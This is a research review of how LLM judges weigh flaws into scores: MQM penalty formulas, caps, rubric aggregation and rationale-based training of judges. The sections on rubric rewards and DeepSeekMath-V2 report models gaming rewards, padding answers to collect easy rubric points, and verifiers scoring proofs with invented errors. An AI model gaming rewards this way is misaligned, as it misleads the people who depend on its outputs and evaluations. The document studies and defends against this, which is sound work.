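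That added rule matters because "in order of importance" is ambiguous. It could mean that completeness only breaks ties between equally accurate answers, or that accuracy counts for somewhat more than completeness, in which case a thorough answer with one mistake might still win. Suppose one answer covers all five parts of a question but gets a date wrong, while another covers three parts correctly. The second answer wins under the rule, so a judge that notices the wrong date but still prefers the first has failed to follow it, whereas without the rule, it would be unclear whether the judge was wrong.

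The drawback of such clarity is that every factual error becomes decisive, so a full and useful answer loses over a misstated page number just as it would over a wrong sum of money.

For later runs, Hany and colleagues gave the judge a reference answer and a new prompt, which again puts key facts ahead of completeness. Under the prompt's second criterion, the answer should avoid facts that the reference does not support, but under a later rule, the judge should not penalise extra detail unless it contradicts the reference. A judge that notices a detail the reference neither supports nor contradicts can't follow both instructions, so the prompt is at fault if the judge lets the detail pass.

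One of the researchers checked 15 of the judge's verdicts by hand and classified 9 as clearly correct, 4 as debatable and 2 as probably wrong. With so few verdicts, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The researcher did not check whether the judge had followed the order of the criteria.

Two experiments described earlier come closer to testing whether judges follow a stated order of priorities. On ContextualJudgeBench, failure to apply the order explained only a small part of the judges' mistakes. In the citation study by Zhao and colleagues, telling judges to put correctness first reduced their preference for citations but also led to unwarranted ties. Judges evidently respond to a priority order, though not always as intended.

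A more direct test would use pairs in which the fuller answer contains an error that the judge can identify when asked about it separately. The judge would compare each pair twice, once with accuracy ranked above completeness and once with the order reversed. A judge that follows the ranking should change its choice. Both orders are needed because a judge that always prefers the accurate answer would pass the accuracy-first version even if it ignored the ranking.

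## Trials of fixed rules for turning flaws into a score

Under a fixed scoring rule, the language model lists an answer's flaws and labels each one by type and severity. A program then looks up the penalty for each label and calculates the verdict. The model might ignore an instruction to put accuracy first, but the program will always apply the penalties. A correctly labelled flaw can therefore go unpenalised only if the rule is too lenient. A rule that set the score to 1 for any critical contradiction would have corrected all 22 scores that the auditor of research packages set too high.

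The idea comes from older research on human judgment. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in almost all of them. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), found that even formulas that weighted every factor equally tended to beat the experts, so the choice of weights often mattered little. He concluded that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant factors but bad at combining them. If LLM judges are similar, they should find the flaws and a program should compute the score. The comparison is imperfect because those studies could check predictions against real outcomes, whereas a grade can often be checked only against another grade.

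### The penalty formula for translations

Translation researchers have the most developed system of this kind, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators mark each error in a translation and label its category and severity, but they don't give the translation an overall score. A formula multiplies each error's type weight by its severity multiplier and adds up the results. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM, gives default multipliers of 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a severe one.

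Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted these weights for a large study of machine translation at Google:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

A segment is usually a sentence. Annotators mark at most five errors in each segment, so its total ranges from 0 to 25. A segment with one major error and two ordinary minor errors gets 7.

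Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of minor errors at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of translation systems and the ability to tell the systems apart, so the weight does not measure how much harm a major error does. They also dropped the "critical" severity because its meaning depends on the context. A wrong dose in a medical leaflet would therefore get the same 5-point penalty as any other major error.

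In the same study, a separate group of professional translators gave each segment an overall rating from 0 to 6. For English to German, their ranking of ten systems (including human translations) matched the formula's except that two adjacent systems were swapped. For Chinese to English, the two rankings were identical apart from a tie. Crowd workers using the same 0–6 scale ranked the systems very differently, and for Chinese to English they put a machine above both human translators. The raters' skill therefore seems to have mattered more than the formula. But these rankings are based on averages over more than a thousand segments, which can hide large disagreements about single segments.

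Some versions of the formula divide the penalties by length. *LQM* (2026) uses

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words))

with 25 points for a critical error. One critical error in a 50-word text gives a score of 50, but the same error in a 1,000-word text gives 97.5. This makes sense as a measure of how often errors occur. It makes less sense if a single error can injure someone.

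One remedy is to add a rule that a critical error always means failure. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tried such a rule on translations of the ancient physician Galen. Six translations contained critical errors but still scored between 87 and 94, enough for a low pass. All six failed under the added rule.

### Letting a language model find the errors

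*The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) describes an early system in which a language model marks the errors and the MQM weights turn them into a score. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to newer reasoning models in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* and compared the fixed rule with the models' own scoring. They measured agreement with expert annotations in three language pairs by averaging one measure for whole translation systems and one for single segments.

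QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, reached 68.3% with the fixed rule and 68.1% when it scored the errors itself, which took much more computation. Changing the rule's penalties also made little difference. It raised the average by 0.33 points for QwQ and 0.23 for DeepSeek-R1, and lowered it by 0.73 for a small version of Llama.

The fixed rule should have had an advantage here, because the experts' scores came from much the same formula. It gained only 0.2 points, which suggests that QwQ's own weighting was not hurting its results much. However, the measure may have been too coarse to detect an improvement. For English to Spanish, every model scored 68.0% on single segments, whichever source material it received.

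Zhan and colleagues also had a second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, score the errors that the reasoning models had listed. The results were close to those Qwen produced without the reasoning models' help, so it is unclear how much Qwen used the lists.

### How a sum can keep the fault

A program applies its rule consistently, but the rule can still let other merits outweigh a serious error. For example, a rule might give an answer 5 points for being accurate and 2 points for each of five topics it covers. An accurate answer that covers two topics would score 9. An answer with a major factual error would get no points for accuracy, but if it covered all five topics, it would score 10 and win.

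A cap prevents this by limiting the total for any answer with a major error, here to 6 points. The accurate answer then wins 9 to 6. A strict priority order goes further by comparing accuracy first and counting topics only to break ties. The table adds two weaker answers to show how the three rules differ.

| Answer | Sum | Sum with cap of 6 | Place under strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, two topics | 9 | 9 | 1st |
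| Accurate, no topics | 5 | 5 | 2nd |
| Major error, five topics | 10 | 6 | 3rd |
| Major error, three topics | 6 | 6 | 4th |

An accurate answer can still lose even if accuracy gets more weight in the sum. With 7 points for accuracy, the accurate answer with two topics would win by 11 to 10, but the one with no topics would still lose. To ensure that an accurate answer wins, accuracy would have to be worth more than all the topics together, and the sum would then rank answers just as the strict order does.

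The cap ranks both inaccurate answers equally, although one is more complete, and still places them above the accurate answer that covers none of the topics. Some people would consider the second result correct, since such an answer is of little use. The strict order avoids both problems, but it ranks an accurate answer above an inaccurate one however little else the accurate answer offers.

Developers have built similar rules into training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds up weighted scores for each criterion but sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a network of criteria in which the credit for one can depend on whether the answer meets another.

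The cumulative marking scheme in *RealMath-Eval* is a simple dependency rule. If Gemini had only had to report the location of the first error in the trigonometry answer, a program could have looked up the running total at that point, and Gemini could not have added marks for "error carried forward".

### TIGERScore and human ratings

The main objection to adding up penalties is that the totals may match human judgments less closely than a judge's overall impression does. Terentowicz and colleagues make this point about TIGERScore, a judge that always derives its score from the errors it lists.

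Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, trained two sizes of Llama 2 as judges on about 42,000 examples, with error analyses written by GPT-4. Each judge locates each error, explains it, suggests a correction and assigns a penalty between 0.5 and 5 points. The final score is the sum of the penalties, so a perfect text scores zero.

*OpeNLGauge* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) compares judges by how well their scores for the factual consistency of news summaries match human ratings. The measure is a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. TIGERScore reached 0.504, GPT-4 scoring directly reached 0.637, and Themis, a trained judge that gives an overall rating, reached 0.684.

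However, the errors TIGERScore reported were often wrong, which could explain the gap even if summing works. Experts checked 65 errors it reported in 40 texts about basketball games. Only 21 pointed to a passage with a real error, and 42 quoted no passage at all. OpeNLGauge, an ensemble of five newer and larger models, pointed to a real error in 303 of 366 reports. Its models also list errors, but each then chooses an overall score, and the average of those scores reached a correlation of 0.689. A fairer test of summing would add up the severities in OpeNLGauge's lists and compare the totals with the scores its models chose.

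Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that finding errors was the larger problem. Across seven tasks, the larger TIGERScore model had an average correlation of 33.7 (out of 100) with the reference ratings, most of which came from people, compared with 36.4 for GPT-4. GPT-4 led because of mathematics, where its correlation was 46.6 and TIGERScore's was 21.6. Without that task, TIGERScore would have been slightly ahead.

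Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a problem with adding up penalties. A long answer can collect many small penalties, while a single error can make a short answer entirely wrong. Under their rule, a one-line answer with one fatal mistake loses at most 5 points, so it scores higher than a long, mostly correct answer that loses 8 points for four 2-point errors.

### Explicit sums and the judge's own total

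*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the same rubric to train a model. Under explicit aggregation, a judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of the satisfied criteria and divides by the total weight. Under implicit aggregation, a form of holistic judging, the judge reads all the criteria with their importance labels and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

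For the explicit sums, they set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. One of the essential criteria is the recommended dose. An answer that gets the dose wrong and meets every other criterion would earn 4.3/5.3, or 81%.

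Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall on medical and scientific questions. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed sums offer more control but "can be brittle". Their headline improvements of up to 31% in medicine and 7% in science are over a judge with no rubric, so they do not show how far implicit aggregation beat fixed sums. The importance labels made little difference. In a separate test, a model trained without them scored 38.8% on medical conversations, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them.

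Leaving the total to the judge worked better, even though a holistic judge can ignore a flaw it has found. Two later studies offer the explanation that when a program awards points separately for each criterion, the model being trained can learn to collect the easy points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, keeping the criteria the same and varying how the reward combined them. It then measured the model's coverage (its score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training) and appropriateness (its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly).

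| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Judge's own overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but halved appropriateness. The trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Limiting the length or changing the weights hardly helped, but grouping the criteria or letting the judge decide the total score recovered between a third and two-fifths of the lost appropriateness.

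The researchers also edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and recorded how each reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the score by about as much as that deletion. Requiring whole groups of criteria to hold removed the gain from naming an item but did not increase the penalty for the deletion.

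Putting too many criteria in one all-or-nothing group weakens the training signal. When all the criteria were in a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers that the model wrote for a question had the same reward for every answer. The model learns from differences in reward within a set, so it could learn nothing from those sets.

These results are limited because a language model scored both measures and every trained version in the table remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The pattern also varied by subject. In writing tasks, training on a weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16 points, and in science, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss.

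*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found a similar effect in another medical model. On the hard part of HealthBench, training on the explicit sum led to a higher score than training on implicit aggregation (56.19 against 50.50), but a lower one after adjustment for length (3.82 against 31.94). The model trained on the explicit sum met more of the criteria (89.6% against 72.9%), but its final answers were about twice as long. The report suggests that a holistic judge stops raising its score once extra points no longer change its overall impression, whereas a sum rises with each one. The judge's failure to count every merit may therefore have kept the model from padding its answers.

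In both studies, the models could adapt their answers to the rule. A sum might cause less trouble when a judge grades finished answers from models that were not trained to score well under it.

### False findings and wrong labels

A fixed rule also applies the full penalty for every reported flaw, even a doubtful one. Suppose an accurate answer in the earlier example covers all five topics and deserves 15 points. If the judge wrongly reports a major error, the answer loses its 5 points for accuracy, and the cap then reduces the remaining 10 to 6. A judge that scored the answer holistically and was unsure about the error could have deducted only a point or two.

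False findings are common enough for this to matter. In the study of technical standards by Shah and colleagues, a cap would apply to roughly 40% to 46% of the correct answers for three of the four judges if each complaint counted as a major error. TIGERScore's larger model gave a perfect score to only 49% of the reference answers that Jiang and colleagues assumed to be free of errors, and to 25% of those in mathematics. Zhan and colleagues found that reasoning models marked errors in translations that experts considered faultless.

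A fixed formula can still underweight a flaw if the judge gives it the wrong severity label. Under MQM's weights, calling a major error minor reduces its penalty from 5 points to 1. In the Polish legal exam, GPT-4o noted that a draft had relied on the wrong paragraph of the law but called this "a minor discrepancy". A penalty formula using that label would have deducted very little. The judge would no longer choose the score, but it would still decide how much the flaw mattered. The mistake would at least be easier to spot, because a reviewer can compare a label with its written definition without reconstructing how the judge arrived at a total.

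Trained linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, which category it belongs to and how severe it is, according to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of the group that maintains MQM. Lommel and colleagues regard this disagreement as a property of language that better training can't remove, and say that a stable rating needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. Most chatbot answers are far shorter, so one doubtful label can decide the score.

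### Learning the combination from ratings

Developers can fit the weights to ratings of whole answers instead of choosing them by hand. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, using ten judges that each scored a different quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. They tested several methods of predicting an overall rating from the ten scores on 2,000 answers and measured how much of the variation in the ratings each method explained.

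| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
| Plain average of ten judges | 49.8% |
| Rescaled scores (simple linear fit) | 54.4% |
| Sum of one fitted curve per judge | 57.5% |
| Small neural network | 57.8% |

The learned combinations beat the plain average, but simple rescaling accounts for more than half of the improvement. The neural network did barely better than the sum of curves. Both can deduct heavily for a low truthfulness score, but only the neural network can learn a cap, which makes the other merits stop counting when that score is low. Either the ratings rarely followed a cap, or there were too few examples for the network to learn one.

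A language model, rather than people, produced the ratings while playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and the researchers chose one character at random for each answer. When they used the average of all 14 characters instead, the sum of curves explained 69.5% of the variation, so part of the original difficulty was that the characters disagreed. The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the predictions, which Sprejer and colleagues call a concern where safety matters. As with the reweighting in JudgeProfile, a learned combination will put accuracy first only if the people or models that supply the ratings do.

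The truthfulness judge's prompt has its own cap, which limits the score to 0.9 out of 4 if one core claim is clearly false. This cap has little effect on the unweighted average of all ten judges. If the other nine give full marks, an answer with a false core claim can still average 3.69. A developer would have to apply the cap to the final score for such an error to decide the verdict.

Criteria with equal weights may also affect the total unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly score good answers above bad ones on every criterion, but by a wider margin on some criteria than on others. For example, it might give 0.6 for an accurate answer and 0.4 for an inaccurate one, but 0.95 for good formatting and 0.05 for bad. With equal weights, formatting then changes the total 4.5 times as much as accuracy does. Converting each score to a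 pass or fail removes the imbalance but produces many more ties.

Some evidence also suggests that the choice of weights matters little in ordinary use. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a judge's verdict on each criterion fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined, using importance scores, another weighting scheme and a hierarchy of criteria. No method gave a consistent improvement, and the study concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. But all the methods it compared were forms of averaging, which let a strong point make up for a serious error. It did not test a cap or a strict priority order.

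## Trials of training

Training is meant to make the judge's own verdict reflect the flaws it finds, rather than leaving the final calculation to a fixed scoring rule. The usual method is reinforcement learning on pairs of answers for which people have already chosen the better one. The judge writes a rationale and picks an answer. It receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the human label and 0 if not, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely.

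This reward does not depend on the judge's rationale. A judge earns 1 for rejecting a bad answer whether it does so because of a false claim or because the answer lacks bullet points. A judge that lists every serious flaw in an answer and then chooses it anyway earns 0, the same as a judge that chooses it without noticing any. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same number applies to every word the judge wrote. Training therefore provides no separate signal for the words in which the judge chose and weighed its criteria.

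Better verdicts after training don't prove better weighting either, because training can also change which flaws a judge detects.

### Matching a judge's reasons to human reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with people's. They took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explain their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations into single points, merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks, leaving 3 to 7 points for each pair. They told it to keep only problems and errors, so the result is largely a checklist of flaws.

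Each judge listed five reasons in order of importance and then chose an answer. Another model matched the judge's reasons to the experts', using each reason at most once so that one broad complaint could not count several times. Each match scored between 0 and 1, and a complaint that did not locate the problem scored 0. The judge's rationale consistency for that pair is the sum of these scores divided by the number of expert reasons. Because the checklist consists mostly of flaws, this measures whether the judge detected them more than how it weighed them.

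The best of 19 models had an average rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100 and a message about playing in advance. The experts preferred response B. Response A omitted the name, used hashtags and ran past 100 characters, while B left out the message about playing in advance. Both models chose B. o3-mini praised B's emojis and its heading, which stated that the text was under 100 characters, but none of its reasons matched the experts'. o3 counted the characters and noticed that A lacked the name. It also noticed B's omission but, like the experts, gave it less weight than A's faults.

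A judge with good reasons can still score low, because it gets no credit for a sound objection that the experts didn't mention. On many pairs, several objections could justify the same choice.

### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

Wang and colleagues then used the experts' reasons in training. Their reward is

reward = average precision × outcome

where the outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Average precision is higher when more of the judge's reasons match and when the matching reasons come earlier in its list. At each matching reason, one takes the share of the list so far that matches, then adds up these shares and divides by the number of expert reasons.

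Suppose the experts and the judge each give three reasons, and the judge's first and third match the experts'. The share of the judge's reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.56. The table compares the product of average precision and outcome with two alternatives, a reward for the verdict alone and the sum of average precision and outcome.

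| Judge's reasons | Verdict | Verdict alone | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three match | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First and third match | Right | 1 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| None match | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three match | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A lucky guess or a good list of reasons followed by the wrong choice earns nothing with the product, but half of the maximum with the sum.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with the product and compared them with the same models trained on verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can see past style, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 84.9% to 87.1% for the 30-billion-parameter model. On JudgeBench, it rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one.

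Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1%, while training on the product raised it to 37.2%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other grew from 18% to 62% with training on verdicts alone, but fell to almost zero with training on the product. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge often picked the winner first and then praised it. A rationale made up of such praise mentions no flaws in the losing answer, so readers can't tell whether the judge found any.

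The improvement in reasons carried over only partly to new material. On a separate set of creative writing, training on the product raised rationale consistency from 23.9% to 25.3%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 16.8%.

Training with the better judge also produced a chat model that was better at creative writing. Wang and colleagues used each 30-billion-parameter judge to train a chat model and scored the models on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. On creative writing, the chat model scored 69.1% with the judge trained on the product and 62.0% with the judge trained on verdicts alone. On the other requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

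### Approval from a second model

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an all-or-nothing version of the same idea. The judge earns a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second model approves its rationale. The second model picks out the deciding factors from a reference explanation and checks that the judge explicitly named them.

Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. According to the reference explanation, response A is better because it shows empathy, while response B is clinical. A judge that chooses A because its bulleted list is easy to scan has the right verdict, but the second model, which checks rationales, should reject the judge's rationale. They call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of right verdicts whose rationales fail the check.

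The researchers trained Qwen3 judges of two sizes, then used each judge to train a separate Qwen3-8B model and averaged that model's scores on eight benchmarks. Before this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9.

| Judge | Right verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts with a rejected rationale | Average score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no judge training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict reward only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
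| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no judge training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict reward only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The verdict-only reward made the larger judge slightly more accurate but worsened its rationales, and the same happened on two other test sets. The reward had little effect on the smaller judge's rationales on HelpSteer3. R-Align reduced the share of rejected rationales for both judges.

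The models trained by R-Align judges had the highest average scores but did not lead on every benchmark. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the model trained by the 8B R-Align judge scored 26.9, compared with 30.3 for its verdict-only counterpart and 32.0 before any of this training. The averages come without margins of error, so differences of one or two points are uncertain.

The reference explanations, written by Gemini 3 Pro, are a weak point. For HelpSteer3 it summarised human comments, but for most of the training data it was told only which answer had won and had to explain why. It was instructed to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justifies the label if the answers don't differ in substance. Some references may therefore be rationalisations of the kind R-Align is meant to prevent. Gemini 3 Pro also checked the rationales in the tests, and as a judge it had the lowest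 share of rejected rationales of any model, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3. It may have done well partly because it was agreeing with itself, though Lai and colleagues compared its checks with people's on 53 cases and found good agreement.

### Whether the verdict follows from the reasons

Both methods reward a judge for giving good reasons alongside a good verdict, without testing whether the reasons produced the verdict. Suppose a judge correctly reports that an answer gives a false dose, then rejects the answer because it is short. The stated reason and the verdict are both correct, so the judge earns the full reward under either method.

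Wang and colleagues describe their aim as "requiring the judge's rationales to structurally necessitate its final label", but their formula doesn't test for this. It also doesn't check how the judge ranks the flaws. Average precision rises when matching reasons come before non-matching ones, but it stays the same if two matching reasons swap places. A judge that lists an awkward heading before a lethal dose gets the same score as one that lists the dose first, as long as the experts mentioned both. R-Align similarly checks whether the rationale covers the decisive factors, but not whether the verdict follows from them.

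The product does create indirect pressure. Expert reasons usually favour the answer that the experts preferred, so a judge can earn a high reward only when its reasons and its verdict point the same way. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. In the published version of their study, reasons and verdicts were inconsistent 16.5% of the time when rewards were based on a sum, compared with 0.9% for the product.

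That is some of the best evidence from training that good reasons don't automatically lead to the right verdict. It also suggests that a suitable reward can train a judge to reach verdicts that match its reasons, at least when it chooses between two answers. The evidence is weaker for scores, where a judge can correctly lower the score but deduct only 1 point when the standard requires 5.

To test whether a judge's reasons produced its verdict, researchers would have to edit the reasons after training and ask the judge for a new verdict, as Terentowicz and colleagues did with untrained judges. Neither training study did this, and neither counted how often its judges named a planted error but did not penalise it.

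Agreement between reasons and verdicts also does not guarantee a useful judge. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 with judges that answered true or false. According to a separate model, rationales supported true-or-false verdicts more often than they supported ratings in seven of eight settings. Yet models trained on the ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. Ratings distinguish between answers that get the same true-or-false verdict, which gives the model being trained more information to learn from. A rating of exactly 6 is also harder to justify in a rationale than a verdict of "false".

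### A checker that compares the flaws with the score

The training method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) checks the link between the flaws a grader notices and the score it gives. The system writes and grades mathematical proofs. Its grader, called a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

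At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, using

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

They saw that a verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors. They therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the problems reported in the verifier's analysis exist and whether they justify the score under the rubric. Mathematicians rated examples of the verifier's work to train this checker. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for its score by the checker's rating of 0, 0.5 or 1.

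The table shows how the checker's published instructions apply to a proof that has a fatal error and that experts scored 0, assuming the output is in the required format.

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Score reward | Checker's rating | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the fatal error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reports only invented errors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

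In the middle row, the verifier notices a fatal flaw but doesn't penalise it enough. The checker halves the reward for this, on top of the reduction for the wrong score.

However, the checker assesses the score only if every reported problem is valid. If the verifier reports no problems, the checker must treat the verifier's error analysis as reasonable, even when the proof is obviously wrong. Only the score reward then discourages the verifier from missing errors. A verifier could also make its analysis fit a generous score by leaving out a flaw or describing it mildly. Checking that the score fits the reported flaws is therefore not enough without a separate check on the score or the list of flaws.

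With the second checker, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. The improvement is hard to interpret because the checker that supplied the reward also measured the quality. The average could have risen because the verifier matched its scores to its findings, invented fewer errors, or reported fewer doubtful ones. Shao and colleagues don't separate these explanations. Since accuracy didn't change, the results don't show that the check corrected any bad scores.

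The checker was also used to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the checker confirmed or rejected the problems the verifier reported. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided the checker confirmed enough of the analyses with that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. Unresolved cases were sent to experts or removed from the dataset. Under this rule, a confirmed fatal error determines the score, however many other analyses praised the proof. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones.

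The model that wrote the proofs needed similar training. When asked to write a proof and grade it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's score and 24% on how well the model assessed its own work. A worthless proof with an honest, well-supported score of 0 earns a reward of 0.24, but the same proof with a false score of 1 earns nothing.

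Wang and colleagues describe their work as extending this checking to questions of preference, but they compared the judge's reasons with people's reasons instead of comparing flaws with the score. Outside mathematics, there is often no agreed rule for how much each flaw should count, so a checker has little to compare the verdict with.

Training for question answering can check support more directly. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer from supplied documents and cite them. A statement that contains a correct answer earns 0.5. A separate model then checks whether the cited document supports the statement, adding 0.5 if it does and subtracting 0.5 if it doesn't, so a correct answer with a bad citation earns nothing for its content. The reward covers only the format of the model's reasoning, so it doesn't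 test whether the reasoning led to the answer. A similar reward for judges could use a separate model to reach a verdict from only the listed flaws and the grading standard, then compare that verdict with the judge's.

### Training the choice of criteria

Hong and colleagues aim more directly at how a judge selects and weighs its criteria. Their method, self-distillation, uses one model in two roles. The student receives a question and two answers and writes its judgment. The teacher also receives a human annotator's short explanation of which answer is better and why. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's at each word, so the student gets guidance when it names a criterion and not just after its verdict.

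In one example, the student was judging a story and assigned a probability of 0.83 to naming originality as a criterion. The teacher was given the annotator's explanation, which stressed details that could be checked against facts, and it spread its predictions over alternatives that included correctness and fidelity. In a sample of 102 judgments, words that named or defined criteria made up 16.7% of the text but 44.4% of the total difference between student and teacher.

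Hong and colleagues also leave out the words that the explanation makes the teacher most certain of, because they think these words teach the student to memorise one phrase. The resulting judges beat judges trained on verdicts alone by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective tasks and do about as well on objective ones such as mathematics and code.

These gains fit the idea that judges often fail by applying the wrong criteria, but they don't show whether judges weigh the flaws they notice any differently. A judge that starts to check factual accuracy may find errors it would otherwise have missed. It may also name accuracy as a criterion, report an error and still choose the answer containing that error because of its style.

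### Agreement between scores and choices

Other training is meant to reduce conflicts between a judge's scores and its choices. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 scored two rewritten sentences 6 and 8 but declared a tie when it compared them.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models first on examples with explicit rubrics, then on pairs of good and biased judgments, and finally by reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter judge's scores agreed with its choices 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% before training, so they still conflicted in about a third of cases. Its agreement with human choices on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%.

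The "consistency reward" in the final stage compares the judge's choices and scores with reference scores, not with each other. According to the published formula, a choice receives 2 if it agrees with the reference scores for the two answers and 0 if not. A score receives 2 minus its distance from the reference, with a minimum of 0. A judge that gets both right will also be consistent, so the reward encourages consistency by rewarding accuracy in each format.

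Consistency doesn't show that a judge weighs flaws correctly. Suppose a detailed medical answer recommends a dangerous dose and a shorter one gives the right dose. A judge that scores the detailed answer 9 and the shorter one 7, then prefers the detailed answer when comparing them, is consistent but has underweighted the error both times. A judge that deducts properly when scoring but still prefers the detailed answer when comparing is inconsistent, although its scores are right. Inconsistency can show that at least one verdict is wrong, but not which one.

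FairJudge also has a fast mode, which gives a verdict without a rationale. It took 79 seconds to judge 1,000 examples, compared with almost 17 minutes in full mode, and Yang and colleagues report only a marginal loss of quality. Part of the training rewards the model when its fast verdicts match its full-mode ones, so it may have learned to reach the same result without writing out the steps. The written rationale may therefore contribute little to its verdicts.

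### Judges that reason at length

Many newer models can reason at length before they answer, which gives a judge more time to look for flaws and compare them before giving a verdict. Lai and colleagues tested versions of several models with and without such reasoning. The table gives their results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Right verdicts, without / with reasoning | Right verdicts with a rejected rationale, without / with reasoning |
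|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% / 76.0% | 20.5% / 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% / 79.9% | 15.7% / 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% / 72.5% | 44.8% / 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% / 77.5% | 24.9% / 29.5% |

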